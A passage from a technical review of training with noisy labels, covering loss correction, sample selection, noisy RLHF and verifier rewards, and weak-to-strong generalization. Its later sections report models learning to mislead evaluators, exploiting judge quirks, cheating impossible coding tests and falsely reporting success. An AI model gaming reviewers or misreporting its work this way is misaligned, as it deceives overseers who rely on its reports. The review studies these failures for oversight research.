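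Further experiments support the explanation. Training only a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network leaves much less room for memorisation, and in this setting forward correction clearly beat uncorrected training at high noise rates. It also gave much more accurate probabilities. With ten labels per image instead of one, its accuracy approached that of training on perfectly selected clean labels.

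Pretraining and blending pairs of training images also helped. On CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise, the version with fixed features reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for ordinary forward correction and 76.0% for DivideMix, a sample selection method. With 50% noise, the better of their two versions reached 88.8% and DivideMix 94.6%, so their description of the approach as fully competitive is somewhat overstated.

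The main experiment shows that an accurate matrix T is not enough when a large network trains for a long time on single labels. Accuracy in T may still matter, because the experiment did not compare the true matrix with a poor estimate at the early peak or on fixed features, where correction helped. Its matrices are also diagonally dominant, so with unlimited data, uncorrected training would find the right class for images with definite labels, and T has little to add. The experiment does not cover cases like tier D, where uncorrected training fails however much data there is.

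One remedy is to put a lower bound on the training loss. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) bases this bound on the minimum average loss that noisy labels impose. In tier D, a model that predicts every approval rate exactly still has an average cross-entropy of 0.42, because individual verdicts remain unpredictable. A network that memorises the verdicts under forward correction reaches 0.25, so a training loss below 0.42 is a sign of memorisation. But calculating this minimum also requires the flip rates.

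Memorisation affects rare examples most. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, considers an example that appears l times in the data, each time with a new noisy label, or equivalently l very similar examples. If its flip rate is e, loss correction with the true matrix beats memorising the labels with probability at least

1 − exp[−2l(½ − e)²]

This bound reaches 90% with six appearances at a flip rate of 5%, but only with 461 at a rate of 45%. Liu proves that for examples that appear only a few times, the correction has a substantial chance of doing worse than no correction. He adds that flip rates may be higher for rare examples because people find them harder to recognise. Rare examples would then need more appearances than common ones to reach the same bound.

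### Selecting examples with a small loss

Sample selection discards suspect labels instead of correcting for them. In *Co-teaching* (2018), a standard method, two networks train side by side, each on the examples where the other's loss is smallest. A setting called the forget rate controls how many examples are left out. The paper left theoretical guarantees to future work.

Small-loss selection relies on networks learning correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) notes that a small loss indicates a clean label only if the classifier is already reliable. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) warns that selection can start too early, before the network has learned the correct labels, or too late, after it has memorised wrong ones.

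*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that, under class-conditional noise, correctly labelled examples have smaller losses than mislabelled examples with the same recorded label. The result holds if the network fits the noisy posterior well enough and every diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row and column. It does not cover comparisons between examples with different recorded labels.

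The five-tier example violates these conditions. The table lists the example's labels in order of loss for a network that has learned every approval rate exactly.

| Verdicts | Share of all labels | Loss | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, all tiers | 47.5% | 0.05 | Yes |
| Wrong answers approved, tier E | 9.5% | 0.05 | No |
| Wrong answers rejected, tier A | 9.5% | 0.05 | Yes |
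| Wrong answers rejected, tier B | 8% | 0.22 | Yes |
| Wrong answers approved, tier D | 6.5% | 0.43 | No |
| Wrong answers rejected, tier C | 5.5% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong answers approved, tier C | 4.5% | 0.80 | No |
| Wrong answers rejected, tier D | 3.5% | 1.05 | Yes |
| All others | 5.5% | 1.6 or more | Mostly no |

A developer who knows that 25.5% of the labels are wrong might discard the 25.5% with the highest loss. That leaves exactly the first four rows. About 13% of the remaining labels are wrong, all of them false approvals from tier E, and the remaining data contain no wrong answers from tiers C and D. The correct rejections in tier D have more than twice the loss of the false approvals there, so a stricter or looser filter would not help.

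Gui and colleagues recommend selecting examples separately within each recorded label, which would work much better here. If the developer knew that 33% of approvals and 8% of rejections were wrong, separate filters would remove nearly all the errors outside tier E and keep the correct rejections in tiers C and D. But they would also discard approvals of correct answers that many reviewers would reject. An approval that only 60% of reviewers would give has a loss of 0.51, which is higher than the loss of a false approval in tier D.

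### What the filter throws away

Hard-to-learn examples have high losses even when their labels are correct, and the harm from discarding them depends on how many similar examples remain. Vitaly Feldman's "long tail" theory (*Does Learning Require Memorization?*, 2019) models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so a dataset contains just one example from many of them.

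Some of these single examples are outliers that are unlikely to recur, so memorising their labels gains nothing. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, and memorising one such label improves accuracy on future examples from the same subpopulation. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds with only one example of each, so it has to memorise both or lose accuracy on the second.

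Some training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable by at least τ for each of these examples that it fails to fit, where τ depends on how common the subpopulations are. For n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, he calculates that τ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits none of them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

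The argument extends to noisy labels. If the recorded label is more likely to be correct than any other by a margin κ, not fitting it increases the expected error by κτ. In tier D, a rejected answer is wrong with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5%, which gives a margin of 0.75. An approved answer is right with probability 59%, which gives a margin of 0.19. Isolated rejections in tier D are therefore well worth memorising, yet they are among the first labels a small-loss filter discards. In tier E the margin is zero, so memorising does not help.

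Forward correction fails on rare, hard examples if the network memorises their labels. Sample selection can prevent this by filtering out those examples, but that may remove the only information about them.

Recent measurements confirm that filters discard many correct labels. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent label noise. After 10 passes through the data, selecting labels by loss at the most lenient of three thresholds kept 41% of the correct labels. Of the labels kept, 62% were correct, hardly more than the 60% expected from random selection. After 60 passes, 79% of the labels kept were correct, but they included only 18% of all correct labels.

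Selecting training examples by their loss can discard all the correct labels in a class. Ma and colleagues examined co-teaching on skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two uncommon classes, because these examples had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled ones in the dataset. Its accuracy on both classes fell to zero. A second selection method, DISC, also discarded all the correct labels in one of them. These classes were rare and not necessarily hard for people to judge, but a new kind of task would also be rare in the training data.

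Other signals may identify wrong labels better than the loss at a single moment. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) tracks each example's loss during training. Correctly labelled hard examples and mislabelled ones started with nearly indistinguishable losses, but the losses on the hard examples then fell steadily, while those on the mislabelled ones were erratic. The hard examples were selected for their high average loss, which produces some of the initial overlap. In *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*, Zou and Xia (2026) compare each example's features with those of its recorded class instead of using the loss. They do this for each kind of data, such as text or images, both separately and combined. Their method produced more accurate classifiers than the alternatives tested on seven datasets with several types of noise. However, their theory assumes that errors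 depend only on the true label and that most of the labels recorded for each class are correct.

Neither approach would necessarily detect the false approvals in tier E, because they are consistent enough for a network to learn them as steadily as it learns correct labels.

It is also hard to check what a filter has removed. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares filtering with randomly removing the same amount of text. On one Russian dataset, a method called confident learning discarded over a third of the training examples and improved the results. On another, removing the 14% to 18% of examples that were flagged worked better than random removal but no better than using all the data. The paper acknowledges that such comparisons do not show how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

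Finding that out requires reliable labels for the discarded examples, which are often the hardest to label. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) ran into this problem when testing whether a filter for construction robots' training data selectively removed images of people in a rare pose. A control for noise in the pose labels undermined the simplest version of the audit, so the evidence for selective removal had to come from other measurements.

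## Preference learning and reinforcement learning from noisy feedback

Loss correction and sample selection both start from a fixed set of labelled examples. When a language model learns from reviewers, it usually writes the examples itself. A reviewer or an automatic judge scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model then writes the next batch, so the reviewer's errors also affect which answers the reviewer sees next.

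### Choosing between two answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two answers instead of judging one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to these comparisons and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have true rewards R₁ and R₂,

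P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)/β))

where β is positive and sets how noisy the choices are.

In this model, the noise already depends on difficulty. If the two rewards differ by d, people pick the worse answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d/β)). That is nearly 50% for answers of almost equal quality, 27% when d equals β, and 5% when d is three times β. The flip rate never exceeds one half, so the better answer is always more likely to be chosen, and plain training can identify it given enough data. The errors also do little harm, because they fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards. Following a single comparison loses at most 0.28β of reward on average, whatever the value of d.

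Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how little this kind of noise matters in the long run. In their model, the rewards of possible answers have standard deviation σ, a share s of answers is relevant to any given prompt, and developers have M comparisons. K limits how far training may move the language model from its starting point. The gain in true reward is then at most

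σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

The noise scale β does not appear in this limit. It affects only the constant in a matching lower bound, so the gain grows at the same rate with noisy comparisons as with perfect ones. But the growth is slow. With s = 1 and K unrestricted, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a large reward model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results closely, with or without label noise.

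All this depends on judges favouring the better answer. Suppose β is 1 and a correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, but a confident tone makes the wrong answer seem worth 2 more than it is. Judges then prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time. Their choices still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with the rewards swapped, so checking the fit or collecting more data would not reveal the mistake. Correct comparisons on easy prompts may not help either, because judges compare answers to the same prompt, and a flexible reward model can learn the right order on easy prompts and the wrong order on hard ones.

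### Preference errors that follow the features of the answers

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared patterns of label error at the same overall error rate. Simulated robots learned to walk or run from comparisons between clips of their movements. A program labelled each pair of clips using the true rewards, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or on pairs with particular features. The robots were trained with RIME, a method related to small-loss selection that treats a label as suspect if it conflicts with the reward model's prediction. The table shows the average final reward over five runs with 30% of the labels flipped.

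| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | Half-cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Nearly equal predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mix of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The walker performed better with most of these targeted errors than with random ones, while the other two robots performed worse. With only 10% of the labels flipped, targeted errors did more harm than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. Results varied a lot between runs, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

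Flipping labels on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards is much harsher than Bradley-Terry noise, though the two may look similar. The researchers flipped every label within the chosen range, so the worse clip was always labeled as better, whereas Bradley-Terry noise would flip at most half. RIME often failed to help with such errors. On the half-cheetah, it was the best of four methods in only 6% of cases, although the other three made no attempt to remove noise.

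The study also used image-interpreting AI models as judges. On a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest judge got 46% of comparisons wrong. A controller trained on its labels still scored −201, while one trained on labels with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Most of the judge's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong preference does little harm. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the largest judge got 30% wrong and no judge's labels led to success. In some images, the goal almost hid the ball. Most of these runs used a single random seed, but they fit the distinction between mostly harmless errors on ambiguous comparisons and errors by a judge that misses a decisive detail.

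Pan and colleagues, who estimated the noise rates of public preference datasets, also developed a reward model for noise that varies between examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. It repeats four steps:

1. Represent each prompt and answer by the internal features of a fixed language model.
2. Set the cost of matching one example's label to another example's predicted reward. The cost is the squared distance between the examples' features plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
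3. Find the cheapest matching that uses only a share κ of the data, and leave the rest unmatched.
4. Update the reward model on the matched pairs.

The best κ is roughly one minus the noise rate. A label that contradicts the labels of similar answers is hard to fit, so it tends to be left out. Pan and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in three datasets and measuring the mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

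| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best rival (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

They then used the reward models to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. SelectiveRM raised its score on one safety test from 0.727 to 0.745 and on another from 0.217 to 0.268, both scored by a second AI model. The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the noise resembles a systematic pattern. False approvals in tier E of the five-tier example agree with the labels around them, so the method can easily match them.

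### The factor J

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a checker that gives each answer 1 or 0, for example by comparing it with a reference answer or running tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes answers with a positive result more likely.

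If the checker rejects right answers at rate r and approves wrong ones at rate a, a right answer earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − r − a

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a share p of the answers is right, the average reward is a + J · p. Subtracting it leaves J · (1 − p) for a right answer and −J · p for a wrong one. With a perfect checker these would be 1 − p and −p, so noise multiplies the whole learning signal by J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, because noise changes the spread of the rewards too. The table applies both steps to the five tiers, where half of the answers are right.

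| Tier | False approvals | False rejections | J | Signal left after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| C | 45% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 65% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| E | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

In tier D, the majority verdict misleads a learner, but GRPO still moves in the right direction because it only compares answers with each other, and right answers get more approvals than wrong ones. This requires the model to write both right and wrong answers to the same question, and the reviewers to approve all wrong answers about equally often. A developer who saw only the average over all tiers, J = 0.49, could not tell that the model learns nothing from tier E.

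Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. If w is the share of wrong answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model

rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The last factor in the formula also makes hard questions slow to learn. In tier D, a model that gets 5% of its answers right improves about 33 times more slowly than one that gets half right.

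The researchers tested this by training a small language model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | False approvals | False rejections | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
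| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Even a slightly negative J destroyed the model's ability. At the same J, false approvals did more harm than false rejections, which is a problem for tier D, where nearly all the errors are false approvals. The experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

Models trained on noisy rewards might not catch up if developers penalize drift from the original model, as they often do. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that with a fixed penalty, noisy rewards lead to a strictly lower final accuracy, because noise shrinks the reward signal but not the penalty. The model still ends up better than it started, provided J is positive.

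### Correcting the reward

If the flip rates are known, a developer can undo the noise on average by replacing each reward with

(reward − a) / (1 − r − a)

which is the same idea as backward correction of a loss. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the rates on a fifth of the training questions. They spoil half of the correct answers, by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and count how often the reward model is fooled. Standard GRPO would cancel the correction when it divides by the standard deviation, so they also replace that with an estimate of its noise-free value.

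The largest gain came with a mathematics reward model that approved 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school-level problems by 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%. For code, the reward model approved 53% of wrong answers and rejected 23% of right ones, which gives a J of only 0.24, and the gains were 1.5 points for one language model and 0.1 for another.

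These experiments used one pair of rates for all questions, and El Mansouri and colleagues leave difficulty-dependent rates to future work. Subtracting the group average already removes a, so in the variant of GRPO without the division, the correction only divides every signal by the same J, which gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. In the five-tier example, this would roughly double the signal in every tier, but tier A would still count three times as much as tier D, and tier E would still contribute nothing. The estimated rates may also be too favourable, since a changed number is probably easier to spot than a mistake the model makes by itself.

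Averaging over a group cancels errors only if they are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the right answers rule-based checkers reject are mostly in a few formats, and that answers to the same question tend to share a format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between failures in groups of eight, although question difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula for effective votes, averaging over eight answers whose failures are this correlated reduces errors only as much as averaging over 1.7 independent ones.

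### Errors that depend on the question

Some experiments had suggested that wrong labels hardly affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one, a model trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong came within 5% of the accuracy reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang used AI models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers.

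Training on this cleaned-up set of errors gave 8% to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers. The model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting any answer in a box. No level of noise was safe, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%.

Zhu and Kang found that five improved versions of GRPO, including one that applied forward correction with the true noise rates, helped little when half the questions had wrong reference answers. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data.

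This may be because the factor J differs between questions. If the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to that question, so r is 100% and J = 1 − 1 − a = −a, which is never positive. Suppose half the questions have wrong references, and 40% of the model's wrong answers to them match the reference. J is then 1 on half the questions and −0.4 on the other half. A correction based on the average J of 0.3 magnifies the harmful signal from the questions with wrong references as much as the useful signal from the rest.

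The value of a matters here too. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that training reinforces a wrong label only if the model can produce it. Zhu and Kang took their wrong references from the same base model that they then trained, so the model produced them easily. It received 149% more reward on them than on correct references and explored less, which they call a confirmation-bias loop. But this explanation is incomplete, because using random numbers as references did even more damage. The model should seldom produce those numbers, yet training on them left it less accurate than before.

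Human errors had a similar effect in a test on Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset by hand and corrected errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction again did not consistently improve results.

Some errors tied to a question are less harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that all wrong answers to them earned a reward. A Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise, although a Llama model collapsed at 30%. One likely reason for the smaller harm is that reversal spreads rewards over many mistakes, while Zhu and Kang's references rewarded the mistakes that the model already tended to make. This agrees with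 the review's main conclusion that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

### How optimisation increases false approvals

The discussion so far has assumed that flip rates stay fixed during training. In practice, they can change even if the reviewers don't, because training changes which wrong answers the reviewers see.

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of right answers to a question, 20% of clumsy wrong ones and 98% of polished wrong ones. Before training, 50% of the model's answers are right, 45% are clumsy and wrong, and 5% are polished and wrong. In the ideal case, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(c × approval rate), where a larger c means stronger optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

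| Strength of optimisation | Share approved | Share right | Wrong answers approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 50% | 28% | 0.67 |
| c = 5 | 94% | 88% | 86% | 0.09 |
| c = 100 | 97% | 33% | 98% | −0.03 |

Optimisation works well at first because moderate amounts remove most of the clumsy answers. But nearly all the remaining wrong answers are polished, so J falls almost to zero. Reviewers approve polished wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so stronger optimisation makes accuracy collapse while approval keeps rising. A developer who measured the reviewers' error rates before training would expect 28% false approvals throughout.

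Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found an early form of this with human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. The rewards came from two reward models, one fitted to human evaluations of such arguments and one to general preferences. They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program.

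After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators' false approval rate on the passages rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second, and the rate on programs rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase. In terms of the five-tier example, training moved the wrong answers from about tier C to tier D.

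The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests, although nobody had told them to mislead. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on models deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates may not apply to careful reviewers of today's systems.

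Later studies found the same pattern with AI judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models through self-play against judges that had no reference answer, and the resulting errors also fooled judges from other model families. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which the judge's pass rate rose while true accuracy stayed flat. The judge still approved 72% of wrong answers when told to reason step by step, but only 1% when it had to solve the problem before seeing the answer. This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, so it helps least when errors come from incompetence.

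Whether a model learns to exploit false approvals depends on how easily it can trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word triggered approval only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because correct answers received more reward. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But some false approvals are harmless. Programming tests that passed faulty programs raised the training reward by 8 points in one study and had almost no effect on accuracy elsewhere.

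More capable models can cause a similar shift without training against the judge. In one study in the review, the share of wrong answers that a judge approved rose from 32% to 83% as the answering models got stronger. The same judge rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the 83% and the 49% applied to the same problems, J would be −0.32, and training on the judge's verdicts would make the model worse.

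Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. They expect training on reviewers' approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, and these could end up in the assessments of whether the next model is safe. Agents might also propose their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one of these would affect all later work that optimised for it. Ten papers that all find the next model safe are much weaker evidence if they rely on the same false assumption.

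Other sciences correct such errors over time, because later experiments or failures in practice expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, since a mistaken assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They cite failures of current models, and these failures appear to get worse on harder tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are evidence that models take such shortcuts, but not yet that reviewers would miss them, because people can still catch many of them fairly easily. If direct human feedback is too unreliable for the hardest research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues say developers can either train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over, or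 find ways to improve the judgements.

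## Learning hard tasks from easy or weak labels

A capable model may well already represent what makes a proof valid or a program safe, because it has learned from a great deal of mathematics and code before any reviewer judges its work. If it does, its skills are more likely to carry over from tasks that people can judge to harder ones. The model then only has to learn from the labels that the developers want correctness, rather than what correctness is, and easy or imperfect labels might be enough for that.

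Methods that model the noise use only the labels to recover the truth, so they fail in tier E of the five-tier example. With easy or weak labels, the missing information comes instead from the model's prior knowledge and from limits on the rules it can easily learn. Suppose a model can follow only two rules, either accepting everything or accepting only what is correct. Over the five tiers, the first rule agrees with 70.5% of the reviewers' labels and the second with 74.5%. Training on the noisy labels therefore selects the second rule, and the model makes no errors, even in tier E. But real models can learn many other rules, some of which fit the labels better than the truth does.

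### A weak model as supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI. They used a *weak supervisor*, a less capable model that stands in for the human reviewer, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the best accuracy it can reach.

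Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak supervisor) / (large model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

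The students' improvement is surprising because a weak model always gives the same example the same label. The noisy Bayes classifier is therefore the weak model itself, and a student that fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained briefly on limited data, but students with much weaker supervisors still often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels.

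One remedy was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's initial predictions being more accurate than its supervisor's labels.

### Same error rate, different errors

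The most relevant experiments for difficulty-dependent noise are in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. They made six sets of labels for each dataset, all as accurate as a particular weak model. One set contained the weak model's own labels. For the other five, they started from the true labels and flipped

- random examples
- the longest prompts
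- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the large model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct.

When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. With the weak model's labels, it improved at first, then began to reproduce the weak model's mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster, since length is an easy feature to pick out. Of these sets, the last may be closest to human error on hard tasks, if long answers are harder to check. The result fits the theory of relative signal strength, in which the overall error rate matters less than where the errors fall.

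A simpler experiment separates the two effects. The researchers took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained a simple classifier, the supervisor, on only some of them. A student that could use all the features could therefore copy the supervisor exactly. It mostly did, and it was hardly more accurate. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to a supervisor's systematic ones. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added.

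In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence stating the weak model's opinion to every prompt. Copying the weak model then took no skill, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

Future models may find human reviewers' mistakes easy to copy, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing that contains such mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, perhaps because nothing in their earlier training had taught them to predict the errors of small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may make their results too optimistic. They also point out that their students had probably read about many of the test tasks. A check on images suggests that this second problem doesn't invalidate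 the results. Students that had never seen image labels before still recovered around half of the gap when an older image classifier supervised them.

### When wrong labels have correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student model can correct its supervisor's errors. They don't use the usual noise models, which treat errors as random flips, because a weak model gives each example the same label every time, whether right or wrong.

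Suppose that a mislabelled example has many neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that most of these have correct labels. A student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong, and that would increase its training loss. The student therefore fits the weak labels best by correcting the mistake. The theory has three main conditions:

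- The weak labels are wrong for less than half of each class.
- The student is robust on average, which means that it usually gives an example and its neighbours the same label.
- The data have an *expansion* property. Any large enough set of mislabelled examples must have neighbours that make up a large enough share of the correctly labelled ones.

For instance, a crude rule might label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly and be no more accurate than it. But one that starts from a pretrained model's representation of the text improves on the rule and can also judge reviews that contain neither word.

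The first condition holds over the five tiers combined, since reviewers approve 46% of wrong answers. It fails within tiers D and E, so the theory can help there only if their wrong answers have neighbours in easier tiers. Paraphrases would not provide such neighbours, because a paraphrase of a persuasive false proof is just as persuasive. On a novel kind of task, reviewers may mislabel an example and all its neighbours, and a robust student would then learn the error more reliably than a less robust one.

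### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes that examples where easy and hard patterns overlap let a student learn something its supervisor cannot. Both models can use the easy patterns, but only the student can use the hard ones. The supervisor labels examples that contain both fairly accurately by relying on the easy pattern. The student learns from those labels what the hard pattern indicates, and it can then label examples that contain only the hard pattern.

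For example, a wrong program might crash as soon as it runs and also have a subtle security flaw. A reviewer who notices only the crash still labels it correctly. After enough such programs, the student may learn that the flaw is a sign of a bad program and reject programs that have the flaw but never crash.

Shin and colleagues build on the theory of Lang and colleagues to bound the student's error within each class on examples that have only the hard pattern:

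error ≤ D + ε − 2cε(1 − u)

Here ε is the supervisor's error rate on those examples, D is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor there, and c measures how strongly the hard examples are connected to the overlapping ones. Among correctly labelled overlapping examples, u is the share on which the student contradicts the supervisor plus the share on which it is not robust. If ε is 40%, D is 30%, c is 0.8 and u is 10%, the student's error is at most 12.4%, less than a third of its supervisor's. If c is zero, the bound rises to 70%, which doesn't guarantee that the student improves on its supervisor.

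In simulations where overlapping examples were rare, the student did badly, sometimes even on easy patterns. As the share of overlapping examples increased, the student's accuracy rose steeply and then approached the level it could reach with true labels.

It is unclear whether novel tasks contain enough overlap. The student cannot learn about a type of flaw that never occurs together with a visible mistake. Training on reviewers' approval could make overlap scarcer, since it removes clumsy wrong answers first. Overlapping examples are also hard to find. Shin and colleagues' method first sets aside the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, on the assumption that these contain only hard patterns. That step would fail with reviewers who confidently approve wrong answers, as in tier E.

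### Results from 2026

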